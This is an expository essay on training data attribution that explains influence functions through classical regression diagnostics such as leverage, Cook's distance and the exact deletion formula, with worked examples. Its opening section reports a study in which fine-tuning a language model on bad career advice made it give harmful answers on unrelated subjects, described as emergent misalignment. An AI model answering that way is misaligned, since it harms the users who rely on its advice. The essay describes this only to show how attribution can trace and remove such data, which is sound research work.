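# What Classical Regression Diagnostics Reveal About the Limits of Training Data Attribution for Large Models

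## The question attribution asks, and the ideas needed to follow it

Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each training example contributed to a chosen behaviour of a trained model. Its tools derive from regression diagnostics, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to check how much a fitted line depends on any one observation. Researchers now apply these tools to language models to find faulty data or trace the source of an unwanted behaviour.

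Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of this kind of problem in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They further trained an open language model, Olmo 3 7B, on 5,900 synthetic exchanges in which an assistant gives a user bad career advice. The exchanges come from the project behind *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to write 6,000 user questions on each of several subjects, with correct and incorrect replies to each. In one exchange, a landscaper with sixteen years' experience wants to move into interior design, and the assistant suggests skipping all courses and watching home renovation shows for six months. In another, an engineer with fourteen years' experience asks for advanced training, and the assistant suggests a free beginners' course.

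After this training, the model gives harmful answers on subjects unrelated to careers, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The test has 44 questions, including what to do about a pan of burning oil and what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers collect ten answers to each question, and a second model grades every answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fits human values.

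The developers of such a model would like to know which of the 5,900 exchanges caused its behavior. They can't find out by sorting good advice from bad, because all of it is bad. Reading the exchanges helps only a little. The landscaper's reply looks worse than the engineer's, but that doesn't mean it changed the model more.

### The counterfactual

The usual way to define "contributed" is to ask what the model would do if its developers had trained it on different data. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the statisticians' method into deep learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, where they asked how a model would change if a training point had been absent. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked instead what would change if a given text were added. *GUDA* (2026), which deals with image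 generators, concerns the absence of a whole group of examples. It specifies that "counterfactual" means a comparison between two trained models, one with the group and one without, and not a claim about causes in an individual case.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes the ideal method as training a model on all the data, removing the examples of interest, retraining under the same procedure, and subtracting one result from the other. When only one example is removed, the difference is the leave-one-out effect. The query is the number whose change one wants to explain, such as the model's error on one test sentence or the average grade over the 44 questions.

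This recipe still leaves much unspecified. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a question about influence is complete only when it fixes the behaviour, the intervention and the training process. In the career case, the behaviour could be the average grade, the intervention the removal of one exchange, and the process a fresh fine-tuning run from the same starting model. Someone who instead doubles the weight of the exchange, or gives the finished model one more training step, is asking a different question. Exact answers to these different questions can rank the examples differently.

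The behaviour is often hard to express as a query, because most attribution formulas need a query that varies smoothly as the model changes, and a judge's grade does not. Paulo and colleagues therefore use the probabilities of sampled answers, each weighted by how far its grade lies from the average for the same question. Strictly, they attribute this stand-in, which may not change in step with the harmfulness they care about.

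### The estimate and the test

"Influence" can mean the counterfactual a researcher wants to know, the formula that estimates it, or what a test of that estimate measures. Much confusion in this field comes from switching between these meanings.

Computing the counterfactual directly in the career case would take 5,900 fine-tuning runs, each leaving out one exchange. Each run would also need to be repeated, because runs on identical data differ by chance. Paulo and colleagues repeat each of their retraining experiments twelve times, which would bring the total here to 70,800 runs. Doing the same for a large model trained on trillions of words would be infeasible.

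An estimator avoids retraining by working from the model that already exists. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, define an attribution method as any function that takes a test input and a training set and returns one score per training example. Even a function that returns random scores meets this definition, so a score alone is not evidence of anything. The best-known estimator is the influence function, the rate at which a fitted quantity changes as the weight of one example changes slightly. A closely related measure is Cook's distance, a single number for how far all the coefficients of a regression move when an analyst deletes one observation.

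The meaning of a score's sign also depends on the convention and the query. In Zhu and Cangelosi's convention, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the error on the test input, so the example is harmful. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses "positive influence" for examples that improve the result. If the query is the model's error in reproducing a harmful reply, a "helpful" example makes that reply more likely.

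The most direct check is a retraining test, which removes or alters examples chosen by their scores, trains the model again, and measures the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues drop the exchanges with the highest or lowest scores and fine-tune on the rest. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, uses training data that contains false facts, such as that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. It removes the ten top-ranked examples for each entity with a false fact and counts how often the retrained model still produces the falsehood.

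A test can also measure something other than the counterfactual it is supposed to check. Removing a fifth of the career data takes out 1,180 exchanges at once. If the harmful answers become rarer, that supports the ranking of the exchanges as a group, but the score of any single exchange could still be wrong. Other tests involve no retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers often check whether the scores pick out deliberately mislabelled examples. Scores that do this well are useful, but they may still predict the results of retraining badly.

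The distinction matters most when two methods disagree. Li and colleagues separate approximation error, where a method estimates its intended quantity inaccurately, from specification mismatch, where two methods are meant to estimate different quantities. Only the first is an error in the calculation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, treats its scores as the model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as predictions of the effect of retraining without it.

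### Loss, gradient and curvature

Suppose a model predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a number w. That number is the model's only parameter, meaning a value that training adjusts. Olmo 3 7B has about seven billion parameters.

Suppose the training data are two rides, one of 1 km for 3 euros and one of 2 km for 4 euros. The loss measures how badly the model fits. Here it is the squared gap between the real and predicted fares, averaged over the rides. At w = 2 the predictions are 2 and 4 euros, and the loss is 0.5. For a language model, the loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a token given a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one given a probability of one in a hundred.

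The gradient is the slope of the loss, with one entry for each parameter. At w = 2 the slope is −1, so a larger w would fit better. Training by gradient descent takes small steps against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, w goes to 2.1, where the slope is −0.5, then to 2.15, and so on towards 2.2, where the slope is zero and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.4. Neither ride fits exactly there. The short ride alone has a slope of −1.6 and the long ride +1.6, and the two cancel. Attribution starts from these separate gradients. The simplest scores, known as gradient similarity, only compare a training example's gradient with the query's. If both losses fall in the same direction, a step that fits the example better also improves the fit on the query.

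Gradient similarity leaves out how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. That information is in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. In the taxi example the Hessian is a single number, 5, so moving w by 0.1 changes the slope by 0.5. With a base fare b as a second parameter, it would be a two-by-two matrix, including an entry for how the slope in w changes as b moves. The higher the curvature, the less a pull from one example shifts the parameters. For seven billion parameters, the matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

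A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The taxi loss is convex and shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point. Replacing w with the product of two parameters, u and v, gives roughly the smallest model that resembles a two-layer neural network. The best fit needs u × v = 2.2, which is satisfied by both u = 1, v = 2.2 and u = −1, v = −2.2. Halfway between these solutions, both parameters are zero, every predicted fare is zero, and the loss rises to 12.5. The loss is therefore non-convex, and each of the two solutions lies on a separate curve of equally good ones. These solutions all predict the same fares, but in a large network, solutions that fit the training data equally well can make different predictions on new inputs.

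The solution that training finds depends partly on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's supposedly random choices. Training heads for one side of the hill if u and v start at small positive values, and for the other side if they start at small negative values. The seed also sets the order of the examples. The twelve repeats in the career experiment combine four random starting points with three shufflings of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the seed can change an example's influence considerably, so the effect of a deletion is better understood as an average over seeds than as the result of one run.

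Researchers usually compare scores with retraining results using a rank correlation, which measures how closely two lists agree in order and ignores the size of the numbers. Suppose a formula ranks four examples A, B, C, D and retraining ranks them B, A, C, D. Of the six pairs, five are in the same order and one is reversed. Kendall's tau, which Li and colleagues use, is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's correlation, which Paulo and colleagues use to compare scores from different models, is calculated from the differences in rank and gives 0.8. Both range from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A formula that overstates every effect a thousandfold can therefore still score 1. It would be useful for choosing which examples to delete, but not for predicting how large an effect the deletion will have.

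### Training stages and adapters

A language model's training data consists of several datasets used one after another. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document this sequence in *Olmo 3* for the model family in the career experiment, and have released the data for every stage. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly general text. Mid-training uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter stage then accustoms the model to long documents. Next, the model learns to imitate sample replies in supervised fine-tuning, and it learns from pairs of better and worse replies in preference training. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones, such as those that a program verifies as correct.

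Anyone doing attribution has to choose which stage of training to examine. Paulo and colleagues start from a supervised fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B, add the career data, and score only those 5,900 exchanges. Whatever the earlier trillions of tokens did to make the model so easy to change is part of the starting point and receives no score. Grosse and colleagues faced the reverse problem: some of the replies they studied came from a fine-tuned assistant, but their calculations covered pretrained models.

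Fine-tuning also doesn't have to adjust the whole model. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the existing weights frozen and learns a small correction to them. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a frozen weight matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α scales the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Paulo and colleagues use rank 32 and compute gradients only for the adapter, which takes far less computation.

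### Four assumptions

Estimating the effect of a deletion without retraining requires assumptions about how training responds. Koh and Liang explicitly assume that the parameters minimise the training loss and that this loss is strictly convex and twice differentiable. In practice, people who use the scores rely on four assumptions.

1. A small reweighting stands in for deletion. The influence function gives the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, and users extend it in a straight line to complete removal. In the taxi example, deleting the short ride moves w from 2.2 to 2, a change of 0.2, and deleting the long ride moves it to 3, a change of 0.8. The straight-line estimate is 0.16 in both cases.

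2. The loss has one minimum. If it has several, "the model trained without this example" does not pick out a single model, and there is no single effect for a formula to estimate.

3. The result does not depend on the training path. This would follow from a single minimum if training always ran until it got there. In practice developers stop early, and they put the data through in stages, so an example from the first day may not count the same as an identical one from the last.

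4. The effects of single removals add up. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* gives the standard influence-function score of a set as the sum of its members' scores. But suppose two identical exchanges teach the same bad habit. Deleting either one may change nothing, because the other still teaches it, and the sum then predicts that deleting both will change nothing either.

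## Deleting one observation from a least-squares fit

In ordinary linear regression, an analyst can calculate the exact effect of removing one observation without refitting the model. The squared-error loss has a single minimum unless some input variables are redundant, and a formula gives the change in the fitted coefficients when the observation is removed entirely. Statisticians built their influence diagnostics on this result.

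### The fitted line and leverage

Suppose the data are five observations, with x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and y = 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. The first four lie exactly on the line y = x, and the fifth lies far to the right of the others and well below that line. Least squares picks the intercept and slope that minimize the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual is the observed value minus the fitted value. The slope equals the sum of the products of each x's deviation from its mean and the matching deviation of y, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of x. Here that is 14/50, or 0.28, and the fitted line, 1.68 + 0.28x, passes through none of the five points.

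Matrix notation covers any number of explanatory variables. Let X have one row per observation and one column per coefficient, so that each row in the example is (1, x), with the 1 multiplying the intercept. There are n rows and p columns, here 5 and 2. If y is the column of observed values and X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped, the least-squares coefficients are

b = (X′X)⁻¹X′y.

The fitted values are ŷ = Xb = Hy, where H = X(X′X)⁻¹X′. Statisticians call H the hat matrix because it turns y into ŷ, "y-hat". Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the observed values, and the weights depend only on the inputs.

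The leverage of observation i is the weight of its own observed value in its own fitted value:

hᵢ = xᵢ′(X′X)⁻¹xᵢ,

where xᵢ is row i of X written as a column. If yᵢ goes up by 1, the fitted value at that point goes up by hᵢ. For a straight line with an intercept, the leverage is 1/n plus the squared distance of x from its mean, divided by the sum of all such squared distances. The mean of x is 4, so the point at x = 10 has a leverage of 1/5 + 36/50 = 0.92. The other four have leverages between 0.20 and 0.38.

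Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, derive the main properties of the leverages hᵢ. Multiplying H by itself gives H again, so hᵢ equals its own square plus the squares of the other entries in its row, and must therefore lie between 0 and 1. The leverages add up to p, so their average is p/n, or 0.4 in the example. When an observation has a leverage of 1, the fit passes through it whatever its value, and one coefficient is in effect used to fit that observation alone. Leverage is most useful when there are many explanatory variables, because an observation can then be ordinary on each variable but still be a very unusual combination, which no scatter plot of two variables at a time would reveal.

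High leverage also tends to make residuals small. If all the errors have the same variance σ², the residual of an observation with leverage hᵢ has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ). An observation with a leverage of 0.92 can therefore have a badly wrong value and still lie close to the fitted line, because it has pulled the line towards it.

### The exact deletion formula

Write A for X′X. This matrix is a sum with one term, xⱼxⱼ′, for each observation j, so deleting observation i leaves A − xᵢxᵢ′. In the same way, X′y loses the term xᵢyᵢ. The coefficients without observation i are therefore

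b₋ᵢ = (A − xᵢxᵢ′)⁻¹(X′y − xᵢyᵢ).

The inverse looks as if it needs a fresh calculation for every deletion. But xᵢxᵢ′ is a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and for such a change there is a shortcut known as the Sherman–Morrison formula:

(A − xᵢxᵢ′)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + A⁻¹xᵢxᵢ′A⁻¹/(1 − hᵢ).

We can check the formula by multiplying its right-hand side on the left by A − xᵢxᵢ′. Since xᵢ′A⁻¹xᵢ = hᵢ, the product is I + [1/(1 − hᵢ) − 1 − hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)]xᵢxᵢ′A⁻¹. The term in brackets is zero, so the product is the identity matrix.

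The next step is to put the shortcut into the expression for b₋ᵢ and multiply out. A⁻¹X′y is b, and xᵢ′b is the fitted value ŷᵢ, so

b₋ᵢ = b − A⁻¹xᵢyᵢ + A⁻¹xᵢ(ŷᵢ − hᵢyᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ).

The last two terms are both multiples of A⁻¹xᵢ. Over the common denominator 1 − hᵢ, their numerators add up to ŷᵢ − yᵢ, which is minus the residual eᵢ. Hence

b − b₋ᵢ = (X′X)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

Every term on the right comes from the fit to the full data, so an analyst can compute all n deletions after inverting one matrix. Welsch and Kuh's program, SENSSYS, produced all their diagnostics and the usual regression results in less than twice the computing time of the regression alone.

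For the point at x = 10, (X′X)⁻¹xᵢ is (−0.28, 0.12). The residual is 4 − 4.48 = −0.48, and dividing it by 1 − 0.92 gives −6. Multiplying the vector by −6 gives (1.68, −0.72), which is subtracted from the coefficients. Deleting the point therefore lowers the intercept from 1.68 to 0 and raises the slope from 0.28 to 1. The new fit is y = x, the line through the other four points.

The −6 is the error in predicting the observation at x = 10 from the line through the other four points. That line predicts 10, and the observed value is 4. In general, eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) is the error in predicting an observation from a fit that excludes it. Including the point at x = 10 closes 92% of this gap, which leaves a residual of −0.48. The residual is therefore small because of the point's own influence on the line, and it is not evidence that the point agrees with the others.

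The straight-line estimate for the taxi fares, 0.16 for either ride, leaves out the same division by 1 − hᵢ. It was therefore nearly right for the short ride, whose leverage of 0.2 gives a divisor of 0.8, and far too small for the long ride, whose leverage of 0.8 gives a divisor of 0.2.

If the loss is half the sum of the squared residuals, the X′X in the formula is the Hessian, and −xᵢeᵢ is the gradient of the observation's own loss. If the query is the prediction at a new input z, its change is z′ times the coefficient change. At x = 7, the line predicts 3.64 with all five points and 7 without the one at x = 10, so the leave-one-out effect is 3.36, which the formula gives exactly without retraining.

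It fails only when the leverage is 1, which makes the divisor zero. This would happen if the other four observations all had x = 1. The slope would then depend entirely on the point at x = 10, and without that point infinitely many lines would fit equally well, an extreme case of collinearity.

### Cook's distance, DFBETAS and DFFITS

A deletion moves all p coefficients at once, and they may be in different units. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined the changes into a single number:

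Dᵢ = (b − b₋ᵢ)′X′X(b − b₋ᵢ)/(ps²).

Here s² is the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − p, an estimate of the error variance. Since X(b − b₋ᵢ) is the change in the fitted values, the numerator is the sum of the squared changes in all n of them. Substituting the deletion formula gives

Dᵢ = eᵢ²hᵢ/(ps²(1 − hᵢ)²).

In the example, s² = 2.88/3 = 0.96. Cook's distance for the point at x = 10 is (0.48² × 0.92) / (2 × 0.96 × 0.08²) = 17.25.

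| x | y | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Slope after deletion | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.96 | −0.96 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.24 | −0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.52 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.80 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.48 | −0.48 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 17.25 |

The point at x = 4 has the largest residual, 1.2, but a Cook's distance of only 0.23. Deleting it lowers the intercept from 1.68 to 1.38 but leaves the slope at 0.28, because the point is at the mean of x. The point at x = 1 has a smaller residual but twice the Cook's distance, because it is farther from the mean.

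Cook interpreted D using the confidence region, the set of coefficient values around b that are compatible with the data at a chosen level. The formula for the region's boundary has the same form as D, so an analyst can compare D with the percentage points of the F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. If D equals the 50% point, the deletion moves the coefficients to the edge of the 50% region, which Cook thought might be cause for concern. In an uncomplicated analysis, the coefficients would ideally stay well within the 10% region after any single deletion. Deleting the point at x = 10 moves them to the edge of the 98% region, compared with the 20% region for the point at x = 4.

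Cook also wrote D as the product of two factors, t²/p and h/(1 − h). The first depends on how badly the model fits the observation, as measured by the studentised residual t, which is the residual divided by its standard error, s√(1 − h). The second depends on how remote the observation's inputs are. Cook gave four hypothetical observations, with studentised residuals of 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.20 and leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, that all have the same Cook's distance. With three coefficients and 24 degrees of freedom, deleting any one of them would move the estimate to the edge of the 95% region. An analyst could reject the observations with t = 3 and t = 5.20 as outliers, but would have to look at the inputs to see why the other two matter.

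Sometimes only one coefficient is of interest, such as the effect of income on saving. For this purpose Welsch and Kuh defined DFBETAS, the change in a single coefficient divided by its standard error:

DFBETASᵢⱼ = (bⱼ − bⱼ,₋ᵢ)/(s₋ᵢ√cⱼ),

where cⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of (X′X)⁻¹. There is one value for every pair of observation and coefficient. Their DFFITS does the same for the observation's own fitted value:

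DFFITSᵢ = (ŷᵢ − ŷᵢ,₋ᵢ)/(s₋ᵢ√hᵢ) = eᵢ√hᵢ/(s₋ᵢ(1 − hᵢ)).

DFBETAS and DFFITS both use s₋ᵢ, the error estimate from the fit without observation i, whereas Cook's distance uses s from the full fit. A gross error in one observation inflates s, which makes that observation's effect look smaller. Leaving the observation out avoids this. For the point at x = 4, DFBETAS is 0 for the slope and 0.57 for the intercept, and DFFITS is 0.91. Neither measure is defined for the point at x = 10, because the other four points lie exactly on a line, making s₋ᵢ zero.

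DFFITS and Cook's distance are otherwise closely related, since the square of DFFITS is pD multiplied by s²/s₋ᵢ². Cook's paper includes a version of D for any chosen prediction, which measures the change against that prediction's standard error. For a given deletion, this version is largest at the deleted observation's own inputs, where it equals pD, so a small pD means that every prediction changes little relative to its standard error.

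### Outliers, leverage and influence

An outlier is an observation whose value lies far from what the model would predict. A high-leverage point has unusual inputs. An influential point changes the fit considerably when deleted. Outliers and high-leverage points are often not influential, because influence requires both some misfit and some leverage.

Changing one value in the five-point example shows this. If y at x = 10 were 10 instead of 4, the point's leverage would still be 0.92, because leverage depends only on the inputs. But all five points would lie on y = x, so deleting that point would not change the fitted line. With the original value of 4, the point determines most of the slope, although its residual is less than half the size of the residual at x = 4.

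Whether the point at x = 10 is also an outlier depends on the kind of residual. Its raw residual of −0.48 is unremarkable, but its studentised residual of −1.73 is the largest in size of the five, compared with 1.37 for the point at x = 4. It also misses the line fitted to the other four points by 6. An analyst who looked only at raw residuals would overlook this point, even though it matters most here.

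In real data, the largest residual, the highest leverage and the greatest influence can belong to three different observations. Cook reanalysed a published data set with 13 observations and four explanatory variables. Observation 6 has the largest studentised residual, 1.71, but a Cook's distance of only 0.08. Observation 10 has the highest leverage, about 0.70, but a Cook's distance of only 0.02. Observation 8 has the largest Cook's distance, 0.31. Cook judged these data well behaved because even deleting observation 8 moves the estimate only to the edge of the 10% confidence region.

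In another of Cook's examples, six economic variables explain US employment from 1947 to 1962. The largest studentised residual is in 1956 and the highest leverage is in 1962, but 1951 has the largest Cook's distance, 0.61. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War, which suggests a reason to look at that year more closely, though not to think its figures are wrong.

Welsch and Kuh found the same pattern in a larger data set. Their regression explains the savings rates of 50 countries in the 1960s by average income, income growth, and the shares of the population under 15 and over 75. Libya and the United States had by far the highest leverage, but deleting Libya changed the coefficients a great deal while deleting the United States hardly changed them. Zambia had an extreme residual, but deleting it was not among the deletions that changed the coefficients most. Every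 large change came from deleting a country with a studentised residual below 2, so a search for large residuals would have missed all of these countries.

### What the diagnostics were for

Welsch and Kuh worried that computers had distanced economists from their data. With a desk calculator, a researcher handled every figure and was likely to notice odd ones. By 1977 the data arrived on a tape and went straight into a regression program. Welsch and Kuh wanted to use the same computing power to direct researchers back to the observations worth rechecking.

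The researcher decided separately what to do about a flagged observation. If it contained a recording error, the researcher could correct or delete it. It might instead reflect a special circumstance that called for an extra variable, or show that the model had the wrong form. It could also be the most informative observation in the data, comparable to a crucial experiment, in which case the researcher should keep it, knowing how much the result depends on it. Welsch and Kuh considered it inefficient to set aside every high-leverage point, since a point like the United States can make the estimates more precise. They also recognized that a researcher could misuse deletion just to improve the model's apparent fit.

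In the savings data, Japan had moderately high leverage and a strong effect on the coefficients. After Welsch and Kuh flagged it, Arlie Sterling, who had collected the data, told them of a mistake in the Japanese figures. The corrected values looked more like those of other countries. This is good evidence that the diagnostics can find bad data, but they had flagged Libya in the same way. Libya's income grew by an average of 16.7% a year, more than any other country's, and the calculation could not show whether that figure was a mistake or an accurate record of an unusual decade. Deleting Libya also made Jamaica the most influential country, an instance of masking.

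Influence also depends on the model. Chatterjee and Hadi (1988) write in *Sensitivity Analysis In Linear Regression* that the variables, the observations and the model's assumptions determine a fitted equation. In the five-point example, replacing x with its logarithm lowers the leverage of the last point from 0.92 to 0.70 and its Cook's distance from 17.25 to 2.85, with the same data. A model in which y rises with x up to 4 and then stays level would fit all five points perfectly, and the point at x = 10 would be the only evidence that the rise stops.

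Statisticians have never agreed on how large a diagnostic value must be to deserve attention. For leverage, Welsch and Kuh used twice the average, 2p/n, which they justified partly by experience and partly by a calculation for normally distributed inputs. In the savings data this gives a threshold of 0.20, which Japan and Ireland only just exceed. For changes in the coefficients, they advised against formal significance tests, which in their view overemphasize residuals and depend on normally distributed errors. They preferred to compare a change with the coefficient's standard error, or with the changes that the other observations in the same data produce.

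Cook's percentages describe how far the estimate moves. They are not a significance test, and D does not follow an F distribution. Analysts have since adopted simpler rules, such as flagging any D above 1 or above 4/n. On the employment data, the threshold of 1 flags no year, while 4/n, which is 0.25 for 16 years, flags both 1951 and 1962. Belsley, Kuh and Welsch (1980) proposed thresholds of 2/√n for DFBETAS and 2√(p/n) for DFFITS, which fall as the data set grows. A fixed threshold would flag fewer observations in larger data sets, because each one has less effect. Falling thresholds will flag some observations in almost any data set, including one with nothing wrong in it.

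The number of measures also grew. *Influence Diagnostics*, a page of the manual for the statistics package SAS, describes an option that prints the whole set from the 1980 book for each observation. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, found the number of proposed measures bewildering. They worked out how the measures relate to one another and concluded that three of them and a few graphs are enough to identify outliers and points with excessive influence. Cook had similarly recommended in 1977 that a regression program print the studentised residual, the leverage ratio h/(1 − h) and D in adjacent columns, so that an analyst can see why an observation is influential as well as how much.

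## Replacing deletion by a small change of weight

The exact deletion formula depends on squared error, which gives the loss the same curvature at every setting of the coefficients. Most other models have no such formula, so an analyst must either refit the model or approximate. Machine learning adopted the approximation that slightly changes an observation's weight and extrapolates the effect in a straight line to deletion.

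### From omission to a slightly lower weight

Jaeckel (1972) introduced the idea in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, as a way to measure uncertainty. In the ordinary jackknife, an analyst omits each observation in turn, recomputes an estimate each time, and combines the results into a variance or a bias correction. Omitting an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead gave it slightly less weight than the others and took the limit as the reduction approached zero, which replaces the repeated recomputation with derivatives.

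For a simple average, the approximation loses little accuracy when there are many values. The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 have a mean of 2.8, and omitting the last one lowers it by 0.3, to 2.5. Using the derivative at full weight to extrapolate linearly to a weight of zero lowers it by 0.24, to 2.56, which is four fifths of the true change. With n values the fraction is (n − 1)/n, so with a thousand values the estimated change is too small by a tenth of one per cent.

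Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used essentially the same derivative to compare estimators, treating each one as a function of a whole distribution. The influence curve shows, for each value x, the rate at which the estimate changes as a small share of the distribution moves to x. For the mean, this rate is x minus the mean, so it grows without limit as x becomes more extreme. The rate for the median is bounded, which is why one extreme value can greatly distort a mean but hardly affects a median.

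Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, brought the idea back to regression diagnostics. "Empirical" means that the observed sample replaces the theoretical distribution. They used the function to assess single observations and groups, with an example from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida. According to Koh and Liang, that paper dealt with 24 observations and 10 parameters, and statisticians working at this scale paid special attention to exact solutions or to the size of the error. This attention was justified, because the average leverage with those numbers is 0.42.

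### Deriving the influence function

The version that Koh and Liang brought to machine learning applies to any model whose parameters minimise a smooth, strictly convex loss. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z with parameters θ, let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise R. Now add a small extra weight ε to one example z. The new minimum, θ_ε, is the point where the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

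∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.

Write Δ for the shift θ_ε − θ̂, Q for the Hessian of R at θ̂, and Q_z for the Hessian of the loss on z alone. For a small shift, each gradient at θ_ε is roughly its value at θ̂ plus its Hessian times Δ. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, the condition becomes

ε∇L(z, θ̂) + (Q + εQ_z)Δ ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε(Q + εQ_z)⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

As ε shrinks, the εQ_z inside the inverse affects only terms of order ε² and smaller. Dropping it and dividing by ε gives the influence function for the parameters:

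I(z) = −Q⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

For a query f, the chain rule gives the score

−∇f(θ̂)′Q⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

The score is the rate at which the query rises as the example gains weight. Every example starts with a weight of 1/n in R, so deleting one corresponds to ε = −1/n. The predicted change in the query is therefore −1/n times the score. This sign convention applies from here on, and when the query is a loss, it matches Zhu and Cangelosi's, in which a positive score marks a harmful example.

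Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian to show what it contributes. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so no two images can point in opposing directions. With the inverse Hessian, many of the harmful images were 7s. The inverse Hessian also raises the score of an example whose gradient points in a direction along which the other data vary little.

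### What the straight line leaves out

Substituting the gradient and Hessian of squared error gives −(X′X)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ as the first-order estimate of the change in the coefficients from deleting observation i. The exact formula also divides this by 1 − hᵢ.

The missing divisor comes from the term εQ_z. At ε = −1/n, Q + εQ_z is the curvature of the remaining data. The derivative instead uses the curvature of the full data, as if the deleted example still constrained the parameters. The difference is small when the example supplies little of the curvature, but large at a leverage of 0.92, where the example supplies nearly all the curvature in its own direction.

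In the five-point data, deleting the point at x = 10 raises the slope from 0.28 to 1. The first-order estimate of the new slope is 0.34, so the true change of 0.72 is 12.5 times the estimated change of 0.0576. The estimate is also too small for the prediction at x = 7, which rises by 3.36 rather than the estimated 0.27.

An exact expression for partial weights shows where the change happens. If observation i has weight w and the others keep a weight of one, the coefficients are

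b(w) = b − (1 − w)(X′X)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ/(1 − (1 − w)hᵢ).

At half weight, the slope is still only 0.33. It reaches 0.58 at a tenth of the original weight, and half of the total change comes after the weight falls below about 7%. A remote point can dominate the slope even with very little weight, so the derivative at full weight gives almost no indication of the effect of deleting the point.

| x | Leverage | True change in slope | First-order estimate | True change ÷ estimate |
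|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.093 | −0.058 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.013 | −0.010 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.22 | +0.012 | +0.010 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 0.92 | +0.720 | +0.058 | 12.5 |

The approximation distorts the ranking of the points as well as the sizes of their effects. The points at x = 1 and x = 10 have estimates of equal size, although deleting the point at x = 10 moves the slope nearly eight times as far. The estimate at x = 10 is too low because the residual there is small.

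Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, argued that deletion diagnostics treat an observation as either exactly what the model assumes or totally unreliable. An analyst might have a milder worry, such as that an observation's error variance is twice or half the assumed value. In regression, giving an observation a weight of w amounts to assuming that its error variance is σ²/w, so small changes of weight address this worry directly.

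Cook measured the effect of changing an observation's weight by the likelihood displacement, which is twice the drop in the original model's log-likelihood when the reweighted estimate replaces the original one. The displacement has its minimum, zero, at the original weight, so its slope there is zero and Cook used its curvature instead. For a single observation in linear regression with known variance, the curvature is 2(1 − hᵢ)²pDᵢ, where Dᵢ is Cook's distance.

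Cook's example has two observations with the same Cook's distance. One has a leverage of 0.95, a small residual and a curvature of 0.02, and the other has a leverage of 0.01, a large residual and a curvature of 6.9. Giving the first observation ten times the variance of the others would not seriously affect the results, but doing the same to the second could change them substantially. Cook concluded that an observation with high local influence must also matter when deleted, but that the reverse need not hold. In the five-point data, using s² for the variance, the point at x = 10 determines most of the slope but ranks third in curvature at 0.44, behind the points at x = 1 (0.73) and x = 4 (0.60).

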